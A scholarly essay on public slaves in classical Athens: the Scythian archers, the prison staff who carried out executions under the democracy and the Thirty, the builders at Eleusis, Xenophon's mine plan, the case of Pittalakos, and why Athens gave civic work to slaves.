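Jean-Christophe Couvenhes dates the end of the force earlier, to the last years of the fifth century. But in *Assemblywomen* the archers are still a danger to anyone who misbehaves in the Assembly, so his date can be right only if Aristophanes was using an old joke about men who were no longer there.

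Ismard is sceptical for a different reason. The comedies that mention public life in such detail also come to an end in the early fourth century, so the evidence may have disappeared rather than the archers. He says Hunter was right to be cautious on this point, although Pritchard cites her among the historians who accept the usual date.

Other evidence for the fourth-century Assembly weakens Ismard's argument. Aeschines' speeches show that by the 340s unarmed citizens were keeping order there, and Aristotle's long account of the Council and Assembly does not mention archers in his own time. The archers had therefore lost their best-known job. Some could have continued as attendants to other magistrates, perhaps under another name, and new public slaves may have taken over part of their work.

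Historians usually explain the change by the cost of the force, since Athens was short of money after its defeat in 404. Pritchard explains the disappearance of the military archers in the same way, calculating that the full corps of 1,600, at a drachma a day, had cost 96 talents a year before the war. The slaves cost much less. Sánchez Sanz points out that replacing them with other public slaves would have saved little, because the city had to support those men too. Replacing them with citizens who already served on the Council could have been cheaper. The Athenians still trusted public slaves, however, since in 375/4 their lawmakers were ready to buy another coin tester.

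### Why use outsiders?

No ancient writer explains why the Athenians bought foreigners to control citizens. Sánchez Sanz thinks they feared that an armed force might help someone seize power. They had good reason to fear this, because in the sixth century, according to Aristotle, the Assembly gave Peisistratus a bodyguard of men with clubs, and he used them to capture the Acropolis and make himself tyrant. Foreign slaves had no party of their own, and no Athenian would have accepted one of them as a ruler.

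The archers' foreign origin would not have stopped an ambitious citizen from giving them orders, and some historians believe that the tyrants' own guards included Scythians. Rotating command probably protected the democracy more than the archers' origin did. The presiding councillors changed ten times a year, so nobody could direct the archers for long or win their loyalty. The Thirty, who did not rotate power, had three hundred whip-bearers of their own.

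The archers' conduct in 411 is a limited test of this explanation. Thucydides says that the oligarchs entered the Council chamber with hidden daggers, supported by 120 young men, and told the councillors to take their pay and leave. He does not mention the archers. Sánchez Sanz regards their absence from the plot as a sign of loyalty. Their absence shows at most that they did not help the oligarchs, since there is no sign that they tried to protect the Council either. Guards without political allegiances may have no reason to resist a coup, even if they are unlikely to start one.

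Foreigners also had no Athenian relatives. A citizen told to remove a disorderly speaker might have found that the man was his cousin or a neighbour from his village. Aristophanes' guard has no such ties to his prisoner and ignores his pleas, so Euripides has to tempt him with a girl. Although the scene is a farce, real archers could also be bribed, even if they had no relatives in the city to favour.

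The Athenians may also not have wanted any citizen to lay hands on an equal. If a slave did it on a magistrate's orders, people could blame the magistrate, as Dikaiopolis does. It is less clear that citizens found this easier to bear. Lysistrata treats the touch of a public slave as an insult, and a free man may have felt the same. Athenians also did lay hands on each other, since the law allowed them to arrest thieves themselves. They can only have objected to a permanent body of citizens with power over the rest.

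Even this objection did not last. By the 340s the Athenians were choosing one of the ten tribes by lot at each meeting to keep order around the speakers' platform. No group gained lasting power from the job, because another tribe might have it next time. In 330 BC Aeschines complained that the laws and the presiding tribe could no longer control disorderly speakers. He was attacking a political opponent and had reason to exaggerate, but he did not propose buying more archers.

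## Prison staff under the democracy and under the Thirty

Like the archers, the public slaves who worked in the Athenian prison used force on citizens, but they took orders from a different board. They guarded prisoners, prepared the hemlock and carried out executions. The oligarchs who seized power in 404 BC needed a prison as much as the democracy had, so these slaves are the best case for studying whom such men obeyed when the government changed.

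### The Eleven and their slaves

The Athenians chose the Eleven by lot to look after the city's prisoners. According to Aristotle, the Eleven executed thieves, kidnappers and pickpockets brought before them who admitted their guilt, and sent those who denied it to a jury court. Under the democracy, the Eleven could therefore legally order a prison slave to kill a man whom no jury had condemned.

The prison was a small building southwest of the Agora. Ismard writes that a corps of public slaves watched the detainees there, but his Athenian evidence for the guards comes from Plato, who does not call them slaves. Plato calls the man who works for the Eleven a *hypēretēs*, a general term that Aristotle also uses for assistants in the lawcourts. Some support comes from a later parallel in the second century AD, when Pliny the Younger, a Roman governor in northern Asia Minor, asked the emperor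 Trajan whether to respect the local custom of using public slaves as prison guards. There is better evidence that the executioner was a public slave, since Aeschines calls him a *dēmosios*.

Killing a man, especially a citizen, brought religious pollution (*miasma*), and Ismard has little doubt that the executioner was a slave because a slave's low status kept the pollution from spreading to the community. He cites no ancient text that gives this reason. Citizens also took part in these deaths, since jurors voted for them and the Eleven gave the order, and a prisoner sentenced to hemlock drank it himself. A simpler explanation may be that prisoners cursed the man who told them to drink, and few citizens would have wanted to make a living by executing their neighbours.

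### Socrates and the servant of the Eleven

Plato's *Phaedo* (translated in 1914), which describes Socrates' last day in 399 BC, gives the fullest picture of the prison. The narrator thinks Plato was ill that day, so Plato must have relied on what others told him. Plato wanted to show how well Socrates died, but he had less reason to invent the prison's routine.

Socrates' friends used to meet at daybreak in the court nearby and wait for the prison to open. On the last morning the doorkeeper, who was the assistant of the magistrates called the Eleven, told them to keep waiting because the Eleven were inside, taking off Socrates' fetters and giving directions for his death.

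The prison guard did not always control access strictly. In Plato's *Crito* (translated in 1914), set shortly before Socrates' execution, Socrates wakes to find his friend Crito beside him and is surprised that the guard let him in before dawn. Crito replies that the guard is used to him by now and that he has "done something for him", which probably means a tip. Letting Crito in was risky for the guard, because Crito had come to persuade Socrates to escape.

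Towards sunset on Socrates' last day, the servant of the Eleven came to tell him that it was time. The servant said that other prisoners grew angry and cursed him when he passed on the authorities' order to drink the poison, but he knew that Socrates would instead be angry with the people who were to blame. Then he burst into tears and left. Socrates told his friends that the man had often come to talk to him in prison, and that they should do as the man asked.

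Plato had a literary reason for this scene, since a jailer who recognised Socrates' goodness made the jurors who condemned him look worse. But a real man in the servant's position might well have made the same excuse, that others had made the decision. The servant delivered the order, though he wept. He and his colleagues could be lenient about the timing. Crito pointed out that other prisoners had eaten, drunk and enjoyed company long after the order came.

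A different man, who in Plato's account had plainly done this many times, brought the poison ready in a cup. Socrates treated him as an expert and asked what to do. The man told him to drink, walk about until his legs felt heavy and then lie down. When Socrates asked if he could pour some out for a god, the man answered that they prepared only as much as they thought was enough. Afterwards he pinched Socrates' foot and asked if he felt it, worked upwards as the body grew cold, and said that Socrates would be gone when the cold reached his heart.

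### The executioner's twelve drachmas

In May 318 BC, the Assembly condemned the elderly general Phocion and several of his associates to death. According to Plutarch's *Life of Phocion*, the hemlock ran out after the others had drunk, and the executioner refused to prepare more unless he was paid twelve drachmas. After a long delay, Phocion asked a friend to give the man his money, remarking that in Athens one could not even die without paying for it.

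The executioner who asked for twelve drachmas may have wanted only to cover his costs, although Phocion's joke makes him look greedy. Plutarch says that this was the price of the hemlock he needed. Perhaps he had to buy it himself, or the city had paid for a fixed number of doses. The remark in the *Phaedo* about preparing just enough also suggests that the prison kept little to spare. Plutarch wrote some four hundred years after the event and was interested in Phocion's calm, so we cannot rely too heavily on the details.

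If the story is true, the executioner could delay a death sentence because nobody else present could or would prepare the dose. He used this power to get twelve drachmas and did not question the sentence. Citizens decided whom he punished and how. Plutarch reports that earlier that day some men in the Assembly had wanted to bring in the rack and summon the executioners to torture Phocion before his execution. The politician Hagnonides refused to propose it, although he said he would gladly have another enemy, Callimedon, tortured if they ever caught him.

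Phocion had led the oligarchy that Macedon imposed on Athens in 322, and the restored democracy condemned him. The prison must have served both governments, although Plutarch does not say whether they had the same executioner. We know more about what the prison staff did during an earlier change of government.

### The arrest of Theramenes

After Sparta defeated Athens in 404, the Spartan commander Lysander intimidated the Assembly into voting for an oligarchy. Aristotle's chapters on the new regime, translated in Livius' *Aristotle on the Thirty*, describe how the Thirty appointed a Council and magistrates from a thousand selected candidates. They also chose eleven guardians of the prison for themselves, so the prison still had a board of eleven. No source records whether the Thirty also replaced the prison's slaves.

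Theramenes was one of the Thirty. According to Xenophon's *Hellenica*, he objected when his colleagues decided that each of them should seize a resident foreigner, kill him and confiscate his property to pay their guards. He had also opposed killing respected citizens who had done no wrong. Critias, the most extreme of the Thirty, accused him of treachery before the Council.

Theramenes defended himself so well that the councillors applauded. Critias realised that they would acquit him, so he consulted the rest of the Thirty and posted men with daggers at the railing, where the councillors could see them. Under the regime's new laws, the Thirty needed the Council's vote to execute anyone on a roll of three thousand favoured citizens, but could kill anybody else without it. Critias announced that he was striking Theramenes off the roll, with the approval of all the Thirty, and that they now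 condemned him to death.

Theramenes leapt to the altar. He demanded judgment under the Thirty's own law and warned the councillors that Critias could strike off their names just as easily. The Thirty's herald then ordered the Eleven to seize him. They came in with their attendants, led by Satyrus. Critias told them that Theramenes was "condemned according to the law" and ordered them to take him to the proper place. Satyrus dragged him from the altar with the attendants' help. The councillors kept quiet because they could see the men at the railing and knew that hired guards filled the space outside.

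As they led him through the Agora, Theramenes shouted that they were wronging him. Satyrus warned him that he would suffer if he did not keep quiet, and Theramenes asked whether he would not suffer even if he did. After drinking the hemlock, he is supposed to have thrown out the last drops, as if playing a party game, and toasted "my beloved Critias". Xenophon reports both jokes only as hearsay.

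Xenophon does not give the attendants' legal status. They were public slaves if the Thirty had kept the existing prison staff, but Satyrus may have brought men of his own. Either way, the order against Theramenes came in the usual form, from their own magistrates and with a claim that the law supported it. A slave who had helped to execute confessed thieves without trial would not have been surprised that no jury had given a verdict. To see what was wrong with the order, he would have had to know the rule about the roll and conclude that Critias had no right to remove a name from it.

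Theramenes' refuge at the altar gave the attendants a much clearer reason to refuse. Greeks of any status knew that dragging a man away from an altar offended the gods, and Theramenes told everyone present that the Thirty were being impious. The attendants still dragged him away, in front of the same men with daggers who had silenced the Council.

In Aristotle's version, the Thirty made the Council pass two laws. The first let them kill any citizen who was not on the roll, and the second took political rights from anyone who had opposed the earlier oligarchy of the Four Hundred, as Theramenes had. This made his death legal under the regime's own rules, and Aristotle describes no struggle at the altar. The two accounts also disagree about when the Thirty disarmed the people. In Xenophon, Theramenes complains that they have already done so, while Aristotle puts it after his death. Xenophon's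 admiration for the way Theramenes died may have influenced his scene. The Eleven's role is easier to believe, since taking a condemned man to the hemlock was their ordinary job.

### The three hundred whip-bearers

When the Thirty chose their prison board, they also acquired three hundred attendants who carried whips. Historians disagree about whether these men were slaves. Ismard calls them slaves and regards them as a variant of the Scythian archers, but for their exact status he refers to a study by Paolo Tuci. Aristotle mentions them only briefly. The Livius translation has "lash-bearers" serving as attendants, and Rackham, in *Arist. Ath. Pol. 35-37*, has "retainers carrying whips", but both phrases could describe either slaves or free men.

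The best argument for Ismard's view is that the archers, like the Thirty's whip-bearers, carried whips and at first numbered three hundred. They were probably still in service in 404, so the Thirty could have taken them over. But Aristotle lists the whip-bearers with the officials whom the Thirty appointed, which sounds more like a new force. The matching number may also be a coincidence, since three hundred men would have given each of the Thirty ten. Xenophon does not help settle the question, because he mentions hired guards and men with daggers at the arrest of Theramenes but no whip-bearers.

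### Whom the staff obeyed

Sánchez Sanz suggests that Athens used public slaves as archers because they could not take power themselves, and this explanation fits the prison slaves too. He compares the archers with the mercenaries who protected tyrants and oligarchs, and who as outsiders could not easily claim to rule either. But this safeguard was limited, because tyrants liked such guards for their willingness to serve whoever controlled them, and slaves bought by a democracy would do the same. Sánchez Sanz allows that public slaves, although they could not hold power, might have been decisive in helping somebody else gain it.

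The arrest of Theramenes suggests at most that the prison slaves' lack of political standing, which made them unlikely to seek power, also left them with no recognised ground for refusing to obey an unlawful ruler. A slave could not vote against the Thirty, speak in the Council or prosecute the Eleven for exceeding their authority. If the attendants at the arrest were free men, the episode is weaker evidence about slaves, but the Thirty still needed people to carry out their executions. Aristotle says that they killed at least 1,500 people, and the prison slaves probably prepared the hemlock for some of them.

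Citizens would not necessarily have behaved better than the public slaves. The Thirty had citizens on their Council and among their magistrates, and they enrolled the three thousand as partners. After the Thirty fell, some of the cavalry, who came from the richer citizens, were among the keenest to stop the democratic exiles from returning. Even Theramenes did not object to using force to keep the people down. He told the Council that the Thirty should have enlisted citizens to do this instead of hiring guards.

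Socrates' experience shows that a citizen could refuse an order from the Thirty, but that few did. In Plato's *Apology* he recalls that the Thirty ordered him and four other men to fetch Leon of Salamis, one of the victims Theramenes later named, for execution. The other four arrested Leon, but Socrates went home. He thought he might have died for it if the regime had not fallen soon afterwards. Citizenship did not protect him from that danger or make the other four refuse. Fear probably explains more of the obedience in these years than legal status does.

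Some slaves took sides against the oligarchs. When the exiles came back in 403, their leader Thrasybulus proposed giving citizenship to everyone who had taken part in the return, and Aristotle says that some of these men were "notoriously slaves". The politician Archinus prosecuted the proposal as illegal, and Aristotle praises him for it. There is no evidence that any of the slaves in the return were public slaves. They had joined an army outside the regime's control, but a prison slave who wanted to resist would first have had to escape his masters.

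The settlement of 403 placed responsibility on officials, much as the servant in the *Phaedo* did. It gave an amnesty to everyone except the Thirty, the ten men who succeeded them, the Eleven and the magistrates of Piraeus, and even these men could receive it if they submitted their accounts. The terms do not mention the attendants. The servant, who told Socrates four years later that others were to blame, may therefore have worked for Satyrus, though we cannot know.

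The restored democracy also executed a man without trial. When one of the returned exiles broke the amnesty, Archinus took him before the Council and persuaded it to execute him immediately as an example. Aristotle approves, because nobody broke the amnesty again. He does not say who carried out the execution, but the city gave this kind of work to its prison slaves.

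## Builders at Eleusis and the case of Pittalakos

Athens owned labourers as well as clerks and guards, and the best evidence for how they lived comes from Eleusis. Worshippers came to this sanctuary of Demeter and Persephone every autumn for initiation into the Mysteries, a secret rite that promised a better life after death. In the 330s and 320s BC the city was building there on a large scale, and the board of commissioners (*epistatai*) that managed the sanctuary's money had its accounts carved on stone.

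### The gang at Eleusis

Two of the surviving accounts give most of the information about the slaves. The fuller one dates from 329/8 (Institute for Advanced Study, *IG_II(2)_01672*). Ismard dates the other to 336/5 or 333/2, but the Institute's *IG_II(2)_01673* dates it to 327/6. Eukles kept the money accounts in the year of this second account. If he was the same man who listed the bronze store, the later date would lengthen his career from at least seventeen years to at least twenty-six.

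In 329/8 the gang consisted of seventeen men. Their overseer may himself have been a slave, and another public slave, Telophilos, kept the accounts. In the other account, some of the slaves hauled stone to the sanctuary. In 336 public slaves also weighed tools in front of the architect, probably to prevent theft of the iron. The commissioners treated the labourers as a number of men to feed, whereas the Athenians had chosen Eukles and Telophilos by a show of hands.

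The commissioners allowed each labourer three obols a day for food, and also bought the men's clothes, hats and shoes. They paid thirty drachmas to have two of the slaves initiated into the Mysteries. Slaves could take part if they spoke Greek and somebody paid the fee, but fifteen drachmas was a month's food money for one of these men. The commissioners probably paid it because uninitiated labourers could not enter the most sacred parts of the sanctuary to work. They also bought an animal for the slaves to sacrifice at the Choes, a drinking festival held in late winter, but a practical reason for that purchase is harder to find.

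### Food money and wages

Most of the work at Eleusis went to people other than public slaves. Carusi, in *The Recruitment and Remuneration of Construction Workers in Classical Athens*, counts thirty-three contracts in the two accounts and finds that the commissioners paid for the majority of jobs by the piece. They paid by the day only for *oikositoi*, literally men "fed at home", whom she identifies as private slaves hired in teams from their owners. These teams put up scaffolding, carried bricks, sifted earth, laid tiles and sawed wood. Their rates varied, but some of those doing heavy work cost one drachma and three obols (nine obols) a day, three times what the city spent on feeding a public slave.

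The comparison makes public slaves look cheaper than they were, because the city had to feed them even on days when there was no work. At three obols a day, a man's food cost 177 drachmas in an ordinary Athenian year of 354 days. The same money would have hired a labourer at nine obols a day for 118 days. The city also had to buy the slave. If he cost around 180 drachmas, roughly what Xenophon's figures for mine slaves imply, the city would have needed about 240 days' work from him in the first year to spend less than it would have on hired labour. In later years about 120 days would have been enough, plus a few more to cover his clothes. A small permanent gang, with hired teams for busy periods, therefore made sense provided the building went on for several years.

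The Eleusis labourers' three obols a day were an allowance for food, so Ismard's statement that public slaves received pay on much the same scale as magistrates is misleading in their case. Jurors also received three obols for a day in court, but they could earn money on other days. We don't know whether the labourers could save any of their allowance or take paid work when the commissioners did not need them.

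### Xenophon's plan for the mines

In about 355 BC Xenophon proposed a different use of public slaves. Athens was short of money after a war with its allies, and in *Ways and Means* he looked for revenue that would let the city support its poorer citizens without exploiting other Greeks. He found it in the silver mines at Laurion, in southern Attica, where private owners were already making money by leasing out slaves.

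Xenophon's main example was Nikias, a rich general of the previous century. Nikias had owned a thousand slaves in the mines and leased them to a Thracian called Sosias, who paid him an obol a day for each man, fed the men, and had to keep their number constant by replacing those who died. Nikias received a thousand obols a day, or about ten talents a year. Xenophon wondered why the city did not copy such owners. He wanted it to buy slaves until there were three for every citizen, and to lease them to mine operators on similar terms.

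The city could begin with 1,200 slaves and spend the income on buying more. Xenophon calculated that in five or six years it would own at least 6,000, who would bring in sixty talents a year. With 10,000 slaves, the income would rise to a hundred talents. His arithmetic works if a slave cost between about 160 and 200 drachmas. At an obol a day, each slave would earn about 60 drachmas a year, so at a price of 180 drachmas, a year's income from three slaves would buy a fourth.

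Even the first target of 6,000 was at least three times the number of public slaves that Ismard estimates for the whole city. If Athens had only 20,000 citizens, the final target was 60,000. Apart from belonging to the city, these slaves would have had little in common with the men at Eleusis. The city would not have used their labour itself, and its officials might hardly ever have seen them. Xenophon wanted the city to mark them with a public stamp so that nobody could steal them, and to make the lessees provide guarantors.

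There is no evidence that Athens tried the plan. Xenophon presented city ownership of mine slaves as something new, which would have been odd if Athens already owned a large workforce at Laurion. Demont nevertheless counts the miners there among the city's slaves, and observes that Ismard does not discuss them because they hardly fit his approach. The plan had obvious drawbacks. The first 1,200 slaves would have cost about 36 talents, which the city would have had to raise before it received any income from them. Xenophon also assumed that the mines could employ any number of men, although a large increase in the supply of slaves for hire would probably have lowered the rent.

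### The quarrel over Timarchos

Pittalakos is the public slave whose private life we know best. He had much more money than the men at Eleusis. Nearly all the evidence comes from a hostile speech, Aeschines' *Against Timarchos* of 346/5 BC. Timarchos was an ally of Demosthenes and was preparing to prosecute Aeschines over the recent peace with Philip of Macedon. Aeschines prosecuted him first, under a law that barred men who had prostituted themselves from addressing the Assembly, and won. In the speech, Aeschines described Pittalakos as one of Timarchos' lovers.

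Fisher (2001), in his commentary on the speech, dates the affair to about 361/0. According to Aeschines, Timarchos spent his days in a gaming house where men threw dice and held cockfights. Pittalakos, "a slave-fellow who is the property of the city", was there too. He had plenty of money and took Timarchos to live with him. Aeschines told the jurors that he would rather die than describe what Pittalakos did to the young citizen. Timarchos sat on the Council in 361/0, so he was at least thirty, older than Aeschines' account suggests.

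Then Hegesandros came back from the Hellespont, where he had been treasurer to a general. Aeschines said that Hegesandros had eighty minas (8,000 drachmas) with him and implied that he had got the money by taking advantage of the general. It was enough to feed the seventeen labourers at Eleusis for more than two and a half years. Hegesandros gambled at Pittalakos' house, where he met Timarchos and persuaded him to change lovers.

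Pittalakos was jealous and angry about the money he had wasted, and kept turning up at Hegesandros' house. One night Hegesandros, Timarchos and some friends got drunk and broke into the house where Pittalakos lived. They threw his dice and gaming equipment into the street and killed his quails and cocks. Then they tied him to a pillar and whipped him for so long that the neighbours heard.

The next day Pittalakos went to the Agora without his cloak, probably to show the marks of the whip, and sat down at the altar of the Mother of the Gods, in front of the Metroon. A crowd gathered, and the Assembly was about to meet. Hegesandros and Timarchos hurried over and begged him to get up, saying it had only been a drunken prank. Timarchos touched Pittalakos's chin and promised to do anything he wanted. Pittalakos believed them and left the altar, but once he was out of the Agora they ignored him.

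### The lawsuits

Pittalakos sued each of them. Before the case came to trial, Hegesandros claimed that Pittalakos was his own slave and tried to take possession of him. This was clever because a master conducted his slave's lawsuits. If Hegesandros had proved his claim, no one else could have sued him over the beating.

A citizen called Glaukon rescued Pittalakos through a procedure known as removal into freedom. If somebody seized a person as his slave, a third party could take that person away and give sureties that the person would appear in court, where a jury decided whether he was free. The rescuer paid a penalty if he lost. Glaukon and Hegesandros sued each other but then handed the dispute to an arbitrator, Diopeithes. Diopeithes came from the same local district as Hegesandros, and Aeschines hinted that the two had once been lovers.

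In Aeschines' account, Diopeithes repeatedly postponed the case to help Hegesandros. Meanwhile, Hegesandros and his brother Hegesippos were becoming important politicians. Pittalakos asked himself who he was to fight such men, and gave up.

Aeschines called a witness for part of this story, Glaukon, whose written statement the clerk read to the jury. The original statement is lost and the version in the manuscripts is a later invention, but Glaukon could certainly have vouched for the dispute over ownership, which makes it the most reliable part of the story. Glaukon was less likely to know what Pittalakos and Timarchos had done in private, and Aeschines did not say that any of the neighbours had come to help or had given evidence about the whipping.

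The quarrel may have been about gambling as much as love. Fisher points out that Hegesandros brought some of his dicing companions to the altar. The Greek text calls the dice in the street "shaken", and a note to the Perseus translation suggests that the audience may have taken this to mean loaded. If Hegesandros had lost some of his eighty minas to a cheat, he had another reason to smash the dice. But according to an ancient dictionary, players shook dice to show each other that nobody had tampered with them, so the word may equally mean that the dice were fair.

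Fisher also suspects that Diopeithes may have decided in favour of Hegesandros. Aeschines would then have had good reason to describe a ruling against Pittalakos as a delay. Both parties normally had to agree on an arbitrator, so it is strange that Pittalakos' side accepted one so close to Hegesandros. Perhaps Pittalakos knew Diopeithes from the gaming tables.

### Slave or freedman?

Aeschines called Pittalakos a public slave, but the lawsuits give historians reason to doubt it. Ismard thinks he was one. As Demont summarizes this view, the legal procedure treated Pittalakos like a free man only because he had no individual owner. Fisher thinks it much more likely that he had been a public slave and was free by the time of the quarrel.

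| Detail in the speech | If he was still a public slave | If he was a freedman |
|---|---|---|
| Aeschines twice says that he belonged to the city | This was true | Aeschines used an old label to make Timarchos look worse |
| He had plenty of money | The city let its slaves keep what they earned | He saved it as a slave or made it afterwards |
| He sued two citizens | He could sue because he had no private master, or a citizen acted for him | Freedmen had the status of resident foreigners and could bring private suits |
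| Hegesandros claimed to own him | Hegesandros was trying to take the city's property | Hegesandros was trying to enslave a free man |
| Glaukon removed him "into freedom" | He was free only from Hegesandros | He was free in the ordinary sense |

Pittalakos's money does not help to show whether he was a slave or a freedman, and his suits help only a little. Since Hegesandros and Timarchos had whipped him like a slave, the natural charge was *hybris*, or deliberate humiliation, which the law prohibited even against slaves. But probably only a citizen could bring that charge, so Pittalakos would have needed a different one whether he was a slave or a freedman. Fisher suggests a private suit for battery, or perhaps for damage to his property. A note to the translation on Perseus proposes that a citizen protector brought the suit in his own name, which would remove the difficulty for a public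 slave. However, Aeschines mentioned no protector before Glaukon, who appeared after the suits had begun.

The whipping does not settle Pittalakos' status either. Hegesandros may have chosen it to treat him as a disobedient slave, but free men could be whipped too. In a speech by Lysias, a young man called Teisis quarrelled with Archippos, invited him in for a drink, tied him to a pillar and whipped him. Fisher wonders whether Pittalakos was claiming to be free when he chose the altar of the Mother, because slaves seeking refuge usually went to the shrine of Theseus, and no other case is known at that altar. But Pittalakos may simply have wanted the largest possible audience on a day when the Assembly was meeting.

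Glaukon's procedure is the best argument that Pittalakos was free. Glaukon, a private citizen, asserted that Pittalakos was free, at the risk of a penalty if the jury disagreed. If Pittalakos had belonged to the city, the obvious answer to Hegesandros would have been to prove that the city owned him. Ismard himself thinks it very likely that Athens kept lists of its slaves for magistrates to consult, yet nobody in the story produces one, and no magistrate tries to recover the city's property.

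The dispute also casts doubt on Ismard's statement that a public slave's status was marked on his skin. If the city had marked Pittalakos, anyone could have refuted Hegesandros' claim by looking at the mark. Xenophon's suggestion of a public stamp for the mine slaves also makes more sense if the city did not already mark every slave it owned.

The best argument that Pittalakos was a slave is that Aeschines called him a slave of the city when discussing Hegesandros' claim to him. Calling him a free man would have made Hegesandros look worse, since enslaving a free man was much more shocking than misappropriating a slave. But Aeschines had already told the jurors that Timarchos lived with a public slave, so he could hardly have called Pittalakos free a few minutes later.

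Fisher's view is more likely, because it gives Glaukon's procedure its normal purpose. But Aeschines does not say when or how Pittalakos became free, or what work he had done for the city. If Fisher is right, the story is not evidence that public slaves could go to law in the same way as free men.

### Money and family

The speech is better evidence about public slaves' property than about their legal rights, because what it implies about property holds even if Pittalakos was a freedman. Aeschines expected the jurors of 346/5 to believe that a public slave could have plenty of money and spend it on a lover. They saw public slaves at work every day, so he would have been foolish to tell them something they knew to be impossible.

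According to Hunt, Ismard argues that public slaves had greater property rights because no individual master had a claim on them and their belongings. A private slave could also keep savings, but his owner could take them at any time. The city could presumably have done the same to a public slave, and no surviving law prevented it. In practice, though, the magistrates who gave him orders changed every year, and none of them could keep his money. A public slave's savings were therefore probably safer than a private slave's, even if the law gave them no more protection.

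Pittalakos probably rented the house he lived in. Foreigners and freedmen could not own land or houses in Attica without special permission from the Assembly, and a slave is unlikely to have had a better right. In the translation, Pittalakos kept Timarchos "in his own house", but the Greek means only that he kept him "with him", and Aeschines later mentions the house where Pittalakos was living.

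The evidence for families is much later and depends on the disputed second names in the lists from Delos. If Ismard is right that these were fathers' names, the authorities there acknowledged slave families. Demont compares the lists with the records of freed slaves at Delphi. Dominique Mulliez found that the second name in those records usually belonged to the natural father, whatever his legal status, but sometimes to the former master. This gives Ismard some support, although recording a father's name is not the same as recognising a marriage or a right to inherit.

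For fourth-century Athens itself, we can say only that some public slaves probably had children who followed them into the city's service. The commissioners at Eleusis gave food money to the seventeen men, but we do not know whether any of them had a wife or children to share it with.

### Honours

The Athenians sometimes thanked public slaves in public. Oliver (2009), in *Honours for a Public Slave at Athens*, studied the decree of 302/1 BC for an individual slave, which survives in more than one fragment. Hunt mentions another case from Ismard's book, in which a garrison's soldiers honoured the public slave who obtained their grain. But he notes that the Athenians did not give public slaves crowns or statues. A citizen secretary such as Phyleus could expect a crown for doing his job well.

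These honours are a problem for the theory, common among anthropologists, that a slave is by definition a person without honour. Ismard uses them to argue that honour did not divide slaves from free people everywhere, and Demont agrees. But the honours are evidence only about slaves whose work the Assembly or a garrison had noticed, and none of the stone carriers at Eleusis is known to have received one.

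On Delos, between 139 and 137 BC, the Athenians let a public slave serve for two years running as priest of Sarapis, an Egyptian god. This is surprising because a priest stood between the community and the gods and had to be a respectable person. Ismard infers that no rule kept public slaves out of the priesthood, and suggests that the city had temporarily taken over the shrine and used its slave to run the cult. This is plausible for Delos, where public slaves often helped with foreign cults, but it would be rash to apply it to the old cults of Athens two centuries earlier, because many of their priesthoods belonged to particular citizen families.

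### Flogging and freedom

Money and honours did not protect a public slave from bodily harm. The speaker in Demosthenes' *Against Androtion* (translated in 1935) told the jurors that the most important difference between slaves and free men was that a slave answered for every offence with his body, while a free man could usually pay money instead. He complained that Androtion had made citizens answer with their bodies, as if they were slaves, when he collected the unpaid property tax.

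Public slaves could be whipped, however skilled they were. The coin tester faced fifty lashes for neglecting his duties and could not pay a fine instead. But only the magistrates who supervised him could impose this punishment. A private citizen had no right to whip a slave of the city, so Hegesandros was wrong to whip Pittalakos even if Pittalakos was a public slave, as Aeschines claimed.

Very little is known about how a public slave could become free. A private owner could simply release his slave, but a magistrate could not release one who belonged to the whole people, so the decision presumably lay with the Assembly. No well-documented case survives from classical Athens. Nikomachos' father must have been freed at some point if he was a public slave, as was alleged, and so must Pittalakos if Fisher is right. In both cases we depend on a prosecutor who wanted the jury to think about the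 slavery and had no reason to explain how it ended.

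## Why Athens gave this work to slaves

No surviving Athenian text explains why the city bought slaves to do so much of its work, but historians have proposed four main reasons. Magistrates who left after a year needed permanent staff. Citizens disliked steady work under someone else's orders. Slaves were easy to punish and had no political careers to protect. Finally, Ismard argues that the Athenians wanted to use expert knowledge without letting experts claim a right to rule, and to administer the city without creating a state separate from its citizens.

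More than one of these reasons may be right, but none of them fits every job equally well.

| Work | Permanent staff | Citizens' dislike | Easy punishment | Keeping expertise out of politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing coins | Good fit: the skill took years to learn | Fair | Good: the law prescribes a whipping | Good |
| Archive and accounts | Good: the secretaries kept changing | Fair: some free men also worked as clerks | Fair: mistakes were hard to detect | Good |
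| Keeping order (the archers) | Poor: citizens later did it in turns | Good | Fair | Poor: the work needed little expertise |
| Prison and executions | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Carrying stone at Eleusis | Poor: there was little to remember | Good | Fair | None |

### Permanent staff

According to Jones's summary, Ismard's book describes the public slaves as a kind of permanent civil service, without which the democracy could not have worked as it did. A secretary who served for only five weeks certainly could not have run the archive alone.

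The rotation of magistrates explains why the coin tester's post was permanent, but not why Nikophon's law required the Council to fill it with a slave. A free man could also have held the post permanently. The Cretan town that hired Spensithios as its scribe gave him the job for life. Athens had many free resident foreigners, some of whom worked in banking and handled silver every day. They could not vote or hold office, so one of them could have tested coins for thirty years without disturbing the rotation.

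Aristotle's remark that cities appoint slaves to subordinate services when they are well off raises the same doubt, because it implies that poorer cities gave these services to free men. Written records could also partly replace a permanent keeper, as they did for the citizen boards that looked after the standard weights in the late third century.

The need for permanent staff explains why Greek cities went on using public slaves under Roman rule. Most magistrates still changed every year, but rich families dominated local politics, so the cities can hardly have been using slaves to protect direct democracy from experts. Ismard reports that at Akmonia, in what is now western Turkey, a slave called Hermogenes counted the Assembly's votes for seventeen years in a row.

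### Work that citizens avoided

In Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, Socrates talks with Eutheros, who has lost his property abroad and lives by manual labour. Socrates warns him that he will soon be too old for it and suggests that he manage a rich man's estate. Eutheros replies that he would find slavery hard to bear. Socrates points out that nobody thinks men slavish for looking after the city's affairs, but Eutheros still does not want to answer to anyone. A man with his feelings might have accepted a magistracy, where he answered to the whole city at the end of a year, but he would probably have refused to work as a clerk, who answered to one man every day.

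Green argues in the London Review of Books that contempt for technical skill and the dullness of much of the work kept class-conscious citizens out of these posts. He concludes that Athens did not need to use slaves to keep ambitious experts from power, because nobody would have let a technician rule. His example is Plato's brother Glaucon, who admits to Socrates in another of Xenophon's conversations that he has never studied the city's revenues. Green thinks the question offended the young aristocrat. But when Socrates asks about the city's spending, Glaucon answers that he has not had time to look into that yet, which sounds more like embarrassment than contempt. He also came from a distinguished family, so his attitude is weak evidence of how a citizen who needed the money would have felt.

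Some citizens took paid work as clerks, as the career of Nikomachos suggests. Demosthenes mocked Aeschines for having been an under-secretary. The insult would not have worked unless people looked down on the job, but it also shows that a citizen had done it. Dislike of such work probably reduced the supply of citizen clerks without eliminating it.

The explanation is more convincing for labourers. The day labourers hired by the commissioners at Eleusis were probably all private slaves, while a free man could be paid by the job rather than by the day. The fleet was an exception, since thousands of free men rowed under orders for daily pay, but they went home at the end of the season.

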